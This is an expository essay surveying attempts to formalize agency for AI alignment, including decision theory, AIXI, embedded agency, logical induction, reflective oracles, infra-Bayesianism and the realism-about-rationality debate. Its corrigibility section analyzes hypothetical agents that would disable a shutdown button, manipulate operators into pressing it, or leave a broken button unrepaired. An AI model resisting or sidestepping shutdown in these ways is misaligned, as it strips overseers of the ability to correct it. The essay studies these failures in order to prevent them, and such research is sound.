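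James Joyce's solution is for the man to deliberate until he is indifferent, which happens when he gives staying a probability of 50.05 per cent. Staying is then worth 0.4995 × $1,000,000 = $499,500, and fleeing is worth the same, 0.5005 × $1,000,000 − $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares object that he will die wherever he goes, so he should at least save the $1,000. They also imagine offering him, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Letting the coin decide would give him a real 50 per cent chance of survival, worth $500,000 minus an average of $500 for the journey, or $499,500. He already values staying and fleeing at that amount, so he refuses to pay the dollar. This seems a serious problem, because he knows that without the coin he is certain to die.

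The best-known case against functional decision theory comes from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In this case, you must take one of two open boxes. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. The left one is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box, and she wrote you a note saying so. Under functional decision theory you should take the left box, because if your decision function's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not put a bomb there.

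Defenders can reply that we should judge the whole policy. Someone who would take the left box saves $100 in all but one case in 10²⁴, so the policy is better on average unless burning to death is as bad as losing $10²⁶. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver who is good at detecting lies will rescue him only if he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Paying gains him nothing after they arrive, so he wouldn't pay under either older theory, and the driver leaves him to die.

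The hitchhiker case makes functional decision theory attractive, but in the bomb case the person already knows the bomb is there, and no choice can now remove it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises the same objection using a man who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under functional decision theory he shouldn't pay, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this man can no longer avoid being blackmailed, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

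Schwarz also doubts that followers of functional decision theory do better overall. Suppose a man who follows the theory is glad to exist but would be miserable if he had children, and his father probably faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man probably wouldn't exist, so under the theory he should have children and be miserable. A causal decision theorist would stay childless and avoid the misery. Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage only in "fair" problems, where outcomes depend on what agents do rather than on how they decide, and they admit that they can't yet define fairness exactly.

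Functional decision theory also depends on what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of this. MacAskill points out that a predictor in Newcomb's problem could do better than chance without running anyone's function, just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On a natural reading of the theory, this is a mere correlation, so you should take both boxes. The right choice has to switch somewhere between this crude predictor and a perfect simulation, and the theory doesn't determine where.

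Schwarz wrote his criticisms as a referee for a philosophy journal, which rejected the paper. But *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), a separate paper, presented the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, so the theory is now part of the academic debate, though not generally accepted.

### Is this another Bertrand paradox?

Decision theory has had both a working calculus and axioms since 1954 for choices that nobody predicts or copies. It doesn't yet have even a working calculus for choices that are predicted or copied, because a working calculus has to give agreed answers to standard problems. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus on Newcomb's problem.

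Bertrand's chord paradox is a hopeful precedent for Newcomb's problem. It also had two convincing answers, and the disagreement disappeared once people specified how they were choosing the chord. Neal similarly asks how Newcomb's predictor works. A predictor that relies on statistical patterns could exist today and be accurate enough for the theories to recommend different choices. In that case, he argues, you should take both boxes. Near-perfect accuracy would require simulating your thoughts, and then you couldn't tell whether you were the real person or the simulation. Taking both boxes gains you an extra $1,000 if you are real, but costs the real person $1,000,000 if you are the simulation. Causal decision theory then favours taking one box, provided that the simulated you cares about the real one's winnings.

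This removes part of the conflict. On the natural reading, functional decision theory gives the same answers for both kinds of predictor. But supporters of evidential decision theory will still take one box when the predictor relies on statistics, and Neal can only hope his realistic examples will change their minds.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that people claim one decision theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes to measure a theory by the average result if everyone in a population had to follow it, and shows that, under certain assumptions, a new theory of his own does best by this measure. An explicit measure is useful, but choosing one can decide the dispute. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box get rich if we make them follow their theory before the predictor examines them, but if we do so after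 the boxes are full, taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking one.

The comparison with Bertrand fails here. Once we specify how to draw a chord, everyone accepts the same probability, and we can check it by drawing chords. In Newcomb's problem, both sides agree on what an experiment would show. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, 1,000 people who take one box would win about $990 million between them, and 1,000 who take both would win about $11 million. Causal decision theorists accept these figures but reply that each person in the second group would have had $1,000 less by leaving the transparent box behind. Neal lists more than a dozen conditions that make the problem exact, but none of them settles whether that reply is good. We still lack a precise definition of what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently, and more detail about the boxes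 can't provide one.

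## How far have embedded agency and related alignment concepts been formalized?

If an agent stands outside its world, that world is a function from actions to observations, so what would happen if the agent acted differently is clear. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) introduced AIXI, the best-known theory of such an agent. AIXI combines decision theory, which works when the agent knows the probabilities, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which supplies them when it does not.

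At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation o and a reward r. It treats every computer program q that could be producing these as a possible environment. A program of length ℓ(q) bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. At step k of m, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The last sum covers the programs that fit both the history so far and an imagined future. Each earlier sum covers the observations and rewards that might follow an action, and each "max" picks the best next action. "Arg max" means the action with the largest total.

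Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter has eight times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. A lever that gives a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 10 under the longer has an expected reward of 8/9 + 10/9 = 2, so AIXI chooses it over a guaranteed reward of 1.5.

No computer can carry out this calculation exactly. Hutter also described a version restricted to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps, but it needs about t × 2^l steps for each action. If l is 100, that is more than 10³⁰ times the limit for a single program.

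AIXI cannot represent a world that contains itself, because its hypotheses are all computable environments and AIXI is not computable. The resource-limited version is also too slow to be included in its own hypotheses. If two AIXI agents play a game, each faces an opponent that its hypotheses exclude.

When the true environment is not on AIXI's list of programs, its decisions suffer more than its predictions. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if a program starts with weight 2⁻¹⁰, AIXI's predictions can never do worse than that program's by more than 10 bits in total, even if every program on the list is wrong. But the known guarantees about AIXI's actions require the true environment to be on the list, and if it isn't, AIXI's beliefs can switch back and forth forever.

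An obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions in the same way as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that people had usually assumed, but not proved, that this would fail. In their example, the reward equals the last action, 0 or 1, and for some series of actions the agent never becomes reliably confident of this rule. The probabilities in this theory can add up to less than 1, because some programs never finish. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, however, it eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. The negative result also depends on somebody choosing the actions to confuse the agent, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose them itself.

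### The four problems of embedded agency

Demski and Garrabrant divide what is missing into four overlapping problems. The first is decision theory, which is a problem because an embedded agent has no function from actions to outcomes.

The second problem is how such an agent can model a world larger than itself. The agent needs to reason at several levels, about tables as well as atoms, and to keep its goals when its understanding of the lower level changes. It must also handle uncertainty about mathematics, since it cannot work out everything that follows from what it knows.

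The third problem, robust delegation, is how an agent can trust a more capable successor, which may be its future self. When people drive to a new city, they plan the route but not every step, and trust themselves to work out the rest. A formal agent has trouble doing this. If it trusts its future conclusions because it trusts its own reasoning, it becomes inconsistent. If it trusts them for no reason, it may put off a task forever, always confident that it will do it later. The successor also has to work out what the original agent wants. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to trying to help a toddler, who will seem to want almost anything if the questions are set up in the right way.

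The fourth is subsystem alignment, or how to stop an agent's parts from working against it. An agent that wants to save the world might create a part that only tries to make money, and that part might favour plans that make money but destroy the world. Such a conflict can also arise by accident, because a search through a large enough set of possible programs may find one with its own goals.

### The five-and-ten problem

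The problem with decisions appears even when an agent only has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose the agent knows its own program and the rules of its world, in which it gets whichever bill it takes. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise it takes the $10.

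Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". P looks false, but the agent can prove it:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. An agent that searches for long enough will find it and, since 5 is more than 0, take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent does get $5. The second half is true as well, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
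3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can follow this argument too, so it can prove that sentence.
4. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.
5. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake, and thinking longer would not help it. Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty either, because if the agent is certain it won't take the $10, the probability of any result given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined.

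One suggested remedy is for the agent to remain slightly unsure of what it will do. But it may then believe that it would take an action it doesn't expect to take only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expect terrible results from that action. Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns what happens. This works in many cases, but Demski and Garrabrant describe one where it fails. A candidate for a security guard job is interviewed by someone who can tell what kind of person the candidate is. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not foresee it, but a candidate who learned from this that stealing is worthwhile would not get the job.

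A third approach is to choose a policy in advance. Suppose Alice draws a high or low card, each equally likely, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses only 25 cents. Updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory, recommends the policy that looked best before the draw. This requires the agent to have foreseen every situation, which is impossible for an agent smaller than its world.

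The example of picking the larger bill matters because people do this easily, yet there is still no general definition of what they are doing. Nobody expects real machines to have trouble with the choice.

### Logical induction

Theorists have made more progress on uncertainty about mathematics, which ordinary probability theory can't represent. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. A true statement about the 87,653rd digit of π follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so anyone who obeys the axioms must be just as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

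*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with a weaker one about betting. Like Ramsey, the paper treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices, here for shares that pay $1 if a statement is true. Each day, a slow theorem-prover adds to the list of proved statements, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited gains while risking only limited losses. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no trader can exploit with a strategy that a computer can work out efficiently.

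Their main theorem is that a computer program can meet this condition. They prove many other properties by imagining a trader who would profit if the property failed. For example, the price of each statement must eventually settle. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high price and repeat, making at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. Similar arguments show that the final prices obey the laws of probability. A logical inductor also learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, if there is no efficient way to predict the digits. It can recognize a pattern of true statements long before anybody proves them one by one.

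Garrabrant and colleagues also handle statements about the market itself, such as "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and everyone should buy it; otherwise, it is false and everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues require traders to change their orders gradually as the price changes, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

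The theory is a weaker form of the Dutch book argument for Kolmogorov's axioms, and it seems the clearest success in this part of the field. But it is an ideal, and its inventors call the program's running time "abysmal". Nobody can calculate how long it will take for the prices to become good, or direct the program to work on a specific question.

Logical induction doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem either. Before 1994, a mathematician could give a sensible answer about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Now that the theorem has been proved, every statement follows from assuming it is false, because a contradiction implies everything. Likewise, once an agent has proved that it will take the $5, every statement follows from "I take the $10." Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that a logical inductor gives reasonable answers about such cases.

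### Agents that predict each other

Another line of work studies agents whose hypotheses include other agents like themselves. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an endlessly repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, if each gives some probability to what the others really do. They called this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to meet with a large set of strategies, because the set must also contain the best replies of players who are uncertain which of its strategies they face.

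*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose every strategy in the set is to cooperate until some fixed round or until the opponent defects, and then always defect. A player's best reply is then also in the set, whatever the player believes about which round the opponent has chosen. If we add "copy the opponent's last move" to the set, the best reply may fall outside it.

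Players cannot just simulate each other, because each simulation would contain another, without end. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this with an imaginary device that answers questions about programs. Given a program and a number p, a reflective oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. The programs can consult the oracle too, even about themselves.

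Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

Leike and colleagues proved that a computer can get ever closer to the answers of one such oracle, though nobody can tell how close it has come. They used the oracle to build a set of strategies that includes every computable one. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the earlier paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, and supplied one. They also proved that players who don't know the rules of the game, or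 even that they have opponents, can come close to a Nash equilibrium. These players explore enough to learn because they sometimes pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act on it for a while.

All of these players have to share one oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. The theory also gives agents unlimited time to think, so it does not cover the small agent in a large world.

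Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, apply these tools to an agent that is uncertain about itself. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so it predicts its own actions along with everything else. A universe with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent starts out expecting some similarity. It therefore treats its own actions as evidence of what others will do, and it cooperates when it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent does as well as it can given its beliefs about how its actions are linked with those of others.

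Their agents follow evidential decision theory, whereas Fallenstein and colleagues used reflective oracles to define agents that follow causal decision theory. Reflective oracles remove the paradoxes of mutual prediction under either theory, so using them doesn't settle which theory an embedded agent should follow.

### Sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed mainly by Vanessa Kosoy, addresses AIXI's need to have the true environment among its hypotheses. It uses a set of probability distributions as a hypothesis instead of a single one, so a hypothesis can specify some parts of the world and leave the rest open. A robot might have exact probabilities for how a cup will slide but only a range for what the people in the room will do. The agent judges each action by its worst expected result across the set, like the cautious person in Ellsberg's urn problem.

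The sets can be closed and convex, meaning they include their boundaries and all mixtures of their members. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* points out that this loses nothing in practice, since a mixture is never worse than the worst distribution in it. The full theory also attaches a constant to each probability measure, according to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). Roughly, the constant tracks what the agent would have gained in situations that did not arise, so that the agent can stick to a policy chosen in advance, as Alice needed to do with her cards.

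*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves bounds on how fast such an agent can learn. Suppose action A succeeds with a probability that may vary between 0.4 and 0.9 from round to round, and action B always succeeds with probability 0.5. An agent that knew this could guarantee an average of 0.5 successes per round by choosing B. Regret is that guaranteed total over all rounds minus the total that an agent without this knowledge gets in the worst case.

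In one standard kind of problem, the agent has A actions to choose from and moves between S states for H steps in each of T episodes. The new bound on regret for this problem is about H√(S³AT), while the best earlier bound was about H²(SAT²)^(1/3). The new bound grows faster with the number of states but more slowly with the number of episodes, so it is much better for long runs. After a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

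These guarantees hold for an agent that can't describe its whole world, but Appel and Kosoy's method takes too much computation to use, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match it. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) takes up this question for simpler problems. Efficient methods exist for a related kind of learning, but they assume the learner knows the set of distributions in advance, while an infra-Bayesian agent has to discover it.

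### What must a capable agent contain?

The results described so far start with an ideal agent. Other theorems start with behaviour and show what an agent must be like to produce it, which makes them easier to apply to existing systems. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that if an agent can pursue a wide range of goals nearly as well as any agent could, its choices reveal the probabilities of events in its environment, to within a known error.

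Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. We let the agent choose between the goal that the door opens at most k times in the next 100 pushes and the goal that it opens more than k times. A competent agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 70, which reveals the probability as the walker's choice about the umbrella did.

A well-known 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby is much weaker than this, though it is often summed up in a way that seems to say the same, as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *General agents contain world models* points out that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must act deterministically.

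The 2025 theorem covered only deterministic agents that can see the full state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions and shows that less versatile agents must contain a world model too. Acting at random therefore doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its environment. These theorems are about what an agent knows, but we have to give the agent its goals to apply them, so they don't help us find out what it wants.

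*Natural Latents* (2025), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, gives conditions for a machine's concepts to match a person's. Suppose Ann and Ben watch many tosses of a bent coin and make the same predictions, but explain them differently. Ben uses a quantity that he could work out from either half of the tosses alone, such as the coin's bias. Ann uses one that makes the two halves independent once she knows it. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Ann's quantity then determines Ben's, so she can translate his concept into her own terms. The result is precise, but few everyday concepts meet its conditions as neatly as a coin's bias does.

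### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, has tried to formalize another kind of reasoning about systems too complicated for proofs. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by assuming that things are independent until they find a reason to think otherwise. For example, about one in 13.8 numbers near a million is prime. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability 1/13.8², or about 0.0052. But n and n + 2 are always both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate. Accounting for divisibility by 3 then multiplies it by 3/4, and the corrections for larger primes bring it to about 0.0069. This estimate agrees well with actual counts, even though it was made without a proof.

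In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu looked for a general procedure for making a best estimate of a quantity from a list of arguments like these. Such a procedure might estimate the chance that a neural network takes a catastrophic action too rare to show up in tests. They listed properties the procedure should have and methods that work in special cases, but didn't find a general method.

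Neyman later stated a more limited conjecture about coincidences. It concerns reversible circuits, such as one that turns 30 bits into 30 bits. About a million of the possible inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit is random, each of these has about one chance in a thousand of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we expect about a thousand such cases. A circuit with none would be an astonishing coincidence unless its structure explained it. The conjecture is that every circuit of this kind, whatever its size, has a short explanation that a computer can check efficiently, using a test that almost no random circuit would pass. This gives the project a precise question, although an answer would not by itself provide the general procedure.

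### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by its operators. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, was the first formal treatment, and it models the problem with a single shutdown button. The agent acts, its operators may press the button, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down if they press the button, and it should neither prevent them from pressing it nor cause them to. Any new agents it builds should behave the same way. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

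The obvious design for an agent with a shutdown button gives it one utility function for its normal work and switches to another, which rewards shutting down, if somebody presses the button. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility from its normal work. If shutting down is worth 5, it gains by disabling the button, and if shutting down is worth 15, it gains by getting somebody to press it. It is indifferent only if the two values are exactly equal, which is hard to maintain because the value of its work keeps changing.

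Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction that always keeps them equal. If somebody presses the button, the agent's utility is

S + E(N if not pressed) − E(S if pressed),

where E is the average the agent expects. It then expects the same utility whether or not anybody presses the button. But this also means that it plans as if nobody will. It won't spend anything to keep the button working, or to build one into its successors.

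The correction can also reward gambling. Suppose a safe plan is worth 8, while a risky one is worth 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the operators press the button whenever the risky plan fails. The risky plan is worth 10 whenever they don't press the button, so the correction also gives the agent 10 when they do. The agent therefore prefers the risky plan, even though that plan is worth only 5 on average. Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all their requirements.

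Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others tried making the agent unsure of what people want. Suppose a robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to its owner. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the owner decide is worth 5 on average if the owner stops the plan only when it is bad, so the robot has a reason to leave the off-switch alone. That reason disappears once the robot is sure of the plan's value, and it weakens if the owner makes mistakes.

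Thornley's proposal drops completeness, an axiom he also criticized in the debate over money pumps. His agent prefers one future to another only if it runs for the same length of time in both. Suppose it will earn 3 coins if it is shut down after one day and 8 if it runs for two days, and disabling the shutdown button costs one coin. Disabling it would leave the agent with 2 or 7 coins, which is worse for either length, so it leaves the button alone. In 2025 Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. He and his colleagues had already trained small agents in simple grid worlds to behave roughly like this, by reducing the reward when they kept choosing the same length.

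This seems the most promising of the three proposals, because it doesn't depend on making two utilities exactly equal or keeping the agent uncertain. But it shares a weakness with Armstrong's. If the button breaks and repairing it costs a coin, the agent won't repair it, because doing so would leave the agent worse off for either length. Thornley aims only at agents that don't resist shutdown. There is still no agreed formal definition of accepting correction more generally, for example by helping operators find a flaw in one's own goals.

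### From one institute to several

Most of this work falls into three periods. In the early 2010s, researchers at MIRI concentrated on self-reference and on whether an agent could trust its successors. MIRI's research agenda, reflective oracles, logical induction and the first paper on corrigibility all appeared between 2014 and 2016. In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant reorganized the open problems around embedded agency, and much of the work since then has been a search for better concepts rather than for solutions to the earlier problems.

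More researchers from outside MIRI now take part in this work. Meulemans and most of his co-authors work at Google, and the 2025 paper on the grain of truth has authors from the University of Waterloo, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as a former MIRI researcher. They use MIRI's reflective oracles to answer their own questions about learning and games, which is some evidence that the concept is useful outside MIRI.

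The table below shows which of the three milestones from the history of probability each concept has reached. An exact definition that supports general theorems counts as an axiom system here.

| Concept | Working calculus | Axiom system | Agreed interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent outside its world | In principle, but nobody can run it | Yes, AIXI | Largely, but no real agent fits it |
| Choice by an embedded agent | No | No | No |
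| Uncertainty about mathematics | Only in the long run | Yes, logical induction | Partly, as betting prices |
| Agents that predict each other | Only with a shared oracle | Yes, reflective oracles | No, causal and evidential versions compete |
| A world too large to model | For simple problems, but slow | Yes, sets of distributions | Partly, as worst-case guarantees |
| Trust in a smarter successor | No | Only for limited cases | No |
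| Subsystem alignment | No | No | No |
| Shared concepts | In special cases | Partly, natural latents | No |
| Heuristic arguments | Case by case | No | No |
| Corrigibility | Only for toy shutdown problems | Only for shutdown, with rival proposals | No |

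## Where does the comparison between probability and agency break down?

The comparison assumes that agency, like probability, has a general mathematical theory for people to find. In September 2018, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave a reason to doubt this, questioning an outlook he called "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the dispute that followed, notes that the participants don't agree on what they disagree about.

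### Momentum and fitness

Ngo started with three properties that people use to describe and predict things: momentum in physics, evolutionary fitness in biology and intelligence in AI. Momentum has a simple equation, mass times velocity, and we can prove things about it. For example, if a 60 kg skater and a 40 kg skater at rest push each other apart and the heavier one moves off at 2 metres per second, the lighter one must move off at 3. Fitness has no such equation. Thick fur helps an animal in the Arctic and harms it in a desert, so to calculate fitness from simpler traits, a biologist would have to describe the whole organism, its genes and its surroundings. Ngo thought this was a fact about fitness itself and that more research wouldn't change it.

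Ngo's other premise was that intelligence is more like fitness than momentum. Brains are messy, and so are artificial neural networks, the closest copies we have. Most human reasoning connects vague concepts in ways that nobody knows how to formalize. Ngo was generally optimistic about describing things with mathematics, but he concluded that we should be less optimistic about describing intelligent thought that way.

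Demski replied that rationality is probably closer to fitness, but that this matters less than Ngo supposed. Fitness also has useful mathematics, such as the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. A gene can spread even if it makes an animal give up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more, because full sisters share half their genes on average, and half of three is more than one. Biologists wanted a theory of evolution even though nobody could write down the fitness of a particular bird, and Demski thinks people who build intelligent machines should want a similar theory.

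Another participant mentioned the Price equation, which predicts how the average of a trait changes between generations. If offspring inherit the trait exactly, the change is

cov(w, z)/w̄,

where z is the trait, w is the number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and the covariance measures how far the two go together. Suppose half the birds on an island have 10 mm beaks and leave one chick each, while the other half have 12 mm beaks and leave three. The covariance is 1 and the average number of chicks is 2, so the average beak grows by half a millimetre, from 11 to 11.5. The equation is exact, but somebody has to count the chicks first.

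Probability theory has the same limitation. Nobody can derive the chance of rain from Kolmogorov's axioms, which only relate probabilities to each other. Momentum is therefore a stricter standard than probability ever met, and the comparison between probability and agency could still hold if agency is like fitness. But a theory of agents might then consist of exact rules whose inputs are very hard to measure. We could have the axioms long before we could apply them to a real system.

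Kosoy objected to the inference that a theory of intelligence must be messy because brains are messy. Nobody expects a simple formula for the coastline of Africa, but we do expect to be able to use fairly simple physics to work out what coastlines a planet can have. A human brain is like one coastline, while a theory of intelligence would cover the whole range of possible minds. Computational learning theory already has results of this kind, such as guarantees about how well a learning algorithm will do on new cases.

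Ngo accepted learning theory as evidence against his view, but as far as he knew it had not been important to the success of deep learning. He compared it to the mathematics of evolution, which is correct but doesn't help anyone build a better bird. From a theory at that level, we might learn only that agents with more computing power do better in new environments. Kosoy answered that theory is most useful when tests are weak, and gave the example of a car that occasionally explodes. If a fault destroys one car in 100,000, someone who tests 1,000 cars will miss it 99 per cent of the time.

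Another doubt was whether good algorithms are simple. The ordinary way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. Faster methods take about n^2.8 or n^2.4, but they are progressively more complicated, and more intelligent algorithms might be too. Kosoy answered that a theory could still describe how performance depends on a program's length and running time, even if there were no simple best program.

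Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had a different objection, that a theory of rationality might exist but be too imprecise to build on. A programmer who writes "x + y" can ignore the underlying circuits because addition almost never fails. Theories of management or government are less reliable. People can use them to draw conclusions about companies or states, but the errors add up if they build further theories on top. Shah expected theories of agency to stay imprecise, and thought that real AI systems were at least two levels above them. One reply was that computers keep working when some of their transistors fail, because the higher levels allow for errors. A theory with reliable margins of error could support more levels, though Shah doubted that the margins would be narrow enough to be useful.

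If Ngo was right, agency may never be formalized. If Shah was right, it may be formalized, but few people outside the field will use the result.

Ngo later restated his doubt by asking how lawlike the best account of intelligence will turn out to be, and whether "perfect rationality" means anything. Einstein learned a lot by imagining what happens close to the speed of light, but a biologist would learn little by imagining an organism with infinitely many offspring. Ngo thought that researchers working on AIXI, decision theory and logical induction were studying a similarly doubtful limit. Demski answered that logical induction is about reasoners with limited computing power, and that his field had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from older theories and was trying to break it down.

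In a 2025 comment on *Agent foundations*, Ngo wrote that his position had moved "dramatically" and that he now endorsed something very close to the realism he had criticized. He didn't argue for the new view there, so the comment doesn't refute his 2018 argument, but it does mean that we should no longer cite him as a sceptic.

### Dice were an easy place to start

*What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?* observes that science spread outwards from systems that were simple by nature, like the planets, or that people had made simple, like low-friction planes. Dice are also simple because people made them so, and they let people check even small differences in probability. The gamblers Galileo wrote about had noticed that three dice total 10 slightly more often than 9. In 11,000 throws, we expect about 1,375 tens and 1,273 nines, a difference of 102, while chance typically shifts the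 difference by about 51. A gambler who made 200 throws a day could make 11,000 in eight weeks.

Thought experiments about agents seldom offer such a check, and in Newcomb's problem even a real experiment would not settle the dispute. But a few problems do have agreed answers. Everyone thinks an agent should take $10 over $5, so a theory fails if its agent takes the $5. Similarly, we can check the probabilities a reasoner gives for unknown digits of π by calculating those digits. Theorists have made more progress on uncertainty about mathematics, where they can check answers, than on how an embedded agent should choose, where they mostly can't. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that checks help theorists make progress.

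This difference should make us expect to wait longer for a working calculus of choice, but it could also make axioms arrive sooner. Probability went without axioms for so long partly because the classical rules worked, and people who study embedded agents have no such rules.

### One concept or several?

"Probability" can mean a degree of belief or a frequency, but the same arithmetic works for both. "Agency" combines at least four ideas: beliefs, goals, a boundary between the agent and its surroundings, and the ability to reason about oneself. *Why Agent Foundations?* lists some of the questions this raises, such as what it means for a part of the world to optimize something.

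Different sciences also see different kinds of agent in the same system. In an example from *a phylogeny of agents*, an economist sees an ant colony as a market, a biologist sees it as a living organism, and a cognitive scientist sees it as a system that processes information. Each has evidence for their view. For instance, economic models predict how the ants forage, and the biologist can explain how the colony adapts. A single mathematical theory may not cover all three views.

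Suppose each of the four ideas independently had a constant 1 per cent chance per year of getting an exact theory. The average wait would be 25 years for the first theory and 208 years for all four. If we count beliefs and goals as already formalized by probability and utility, the average wait for both of the others would be 150 years. The 1 per cent rate is only illustrative, but the example shows why useful parts of a theory could arrive long before the whole.

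Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that alignment requires understanding every aspect of intelligent agency. If an AI system lacks an aspect we don't understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, dangerous systems. If it has that aspect, we don't know how the system works, and it is probably misaligned because alignment is a small target. This argument is good for a system meant to protect humanity, but weaker for systems that do ordinary work under supervision, where a theory of safe shutdown might be useful on its own.

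### Ideal agents and real ones

A theory of agents can be normative, describing how an agent should choose, or descriptive, describing how real agents do choose. Mathematicians formalizing probability hardly had to decide between the two, because frequencies in a finite series automatically obey Kolmogorov's axioms and many philosophers think that degrees of belief should obey them. For agents, the two kinds of theory differ, since the axioms of expected utility poorly describe how people choose between Allais's gambles but may still be right for an ideal agent.

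*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats descriptive theory, which aims to determine whether a system is an agent and what it wants, as one of five key problems. A measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter could help. It scores an agent by its average reward in every computable environment, giving more weight to environments with shorter programs, as AIXI does. But a program's length depends on the programming language. If an environment takes 100 more bits to describe in another language, its weight falls by a factor of about 10³⁰, so changing the language may reverse the ranking of two agents.

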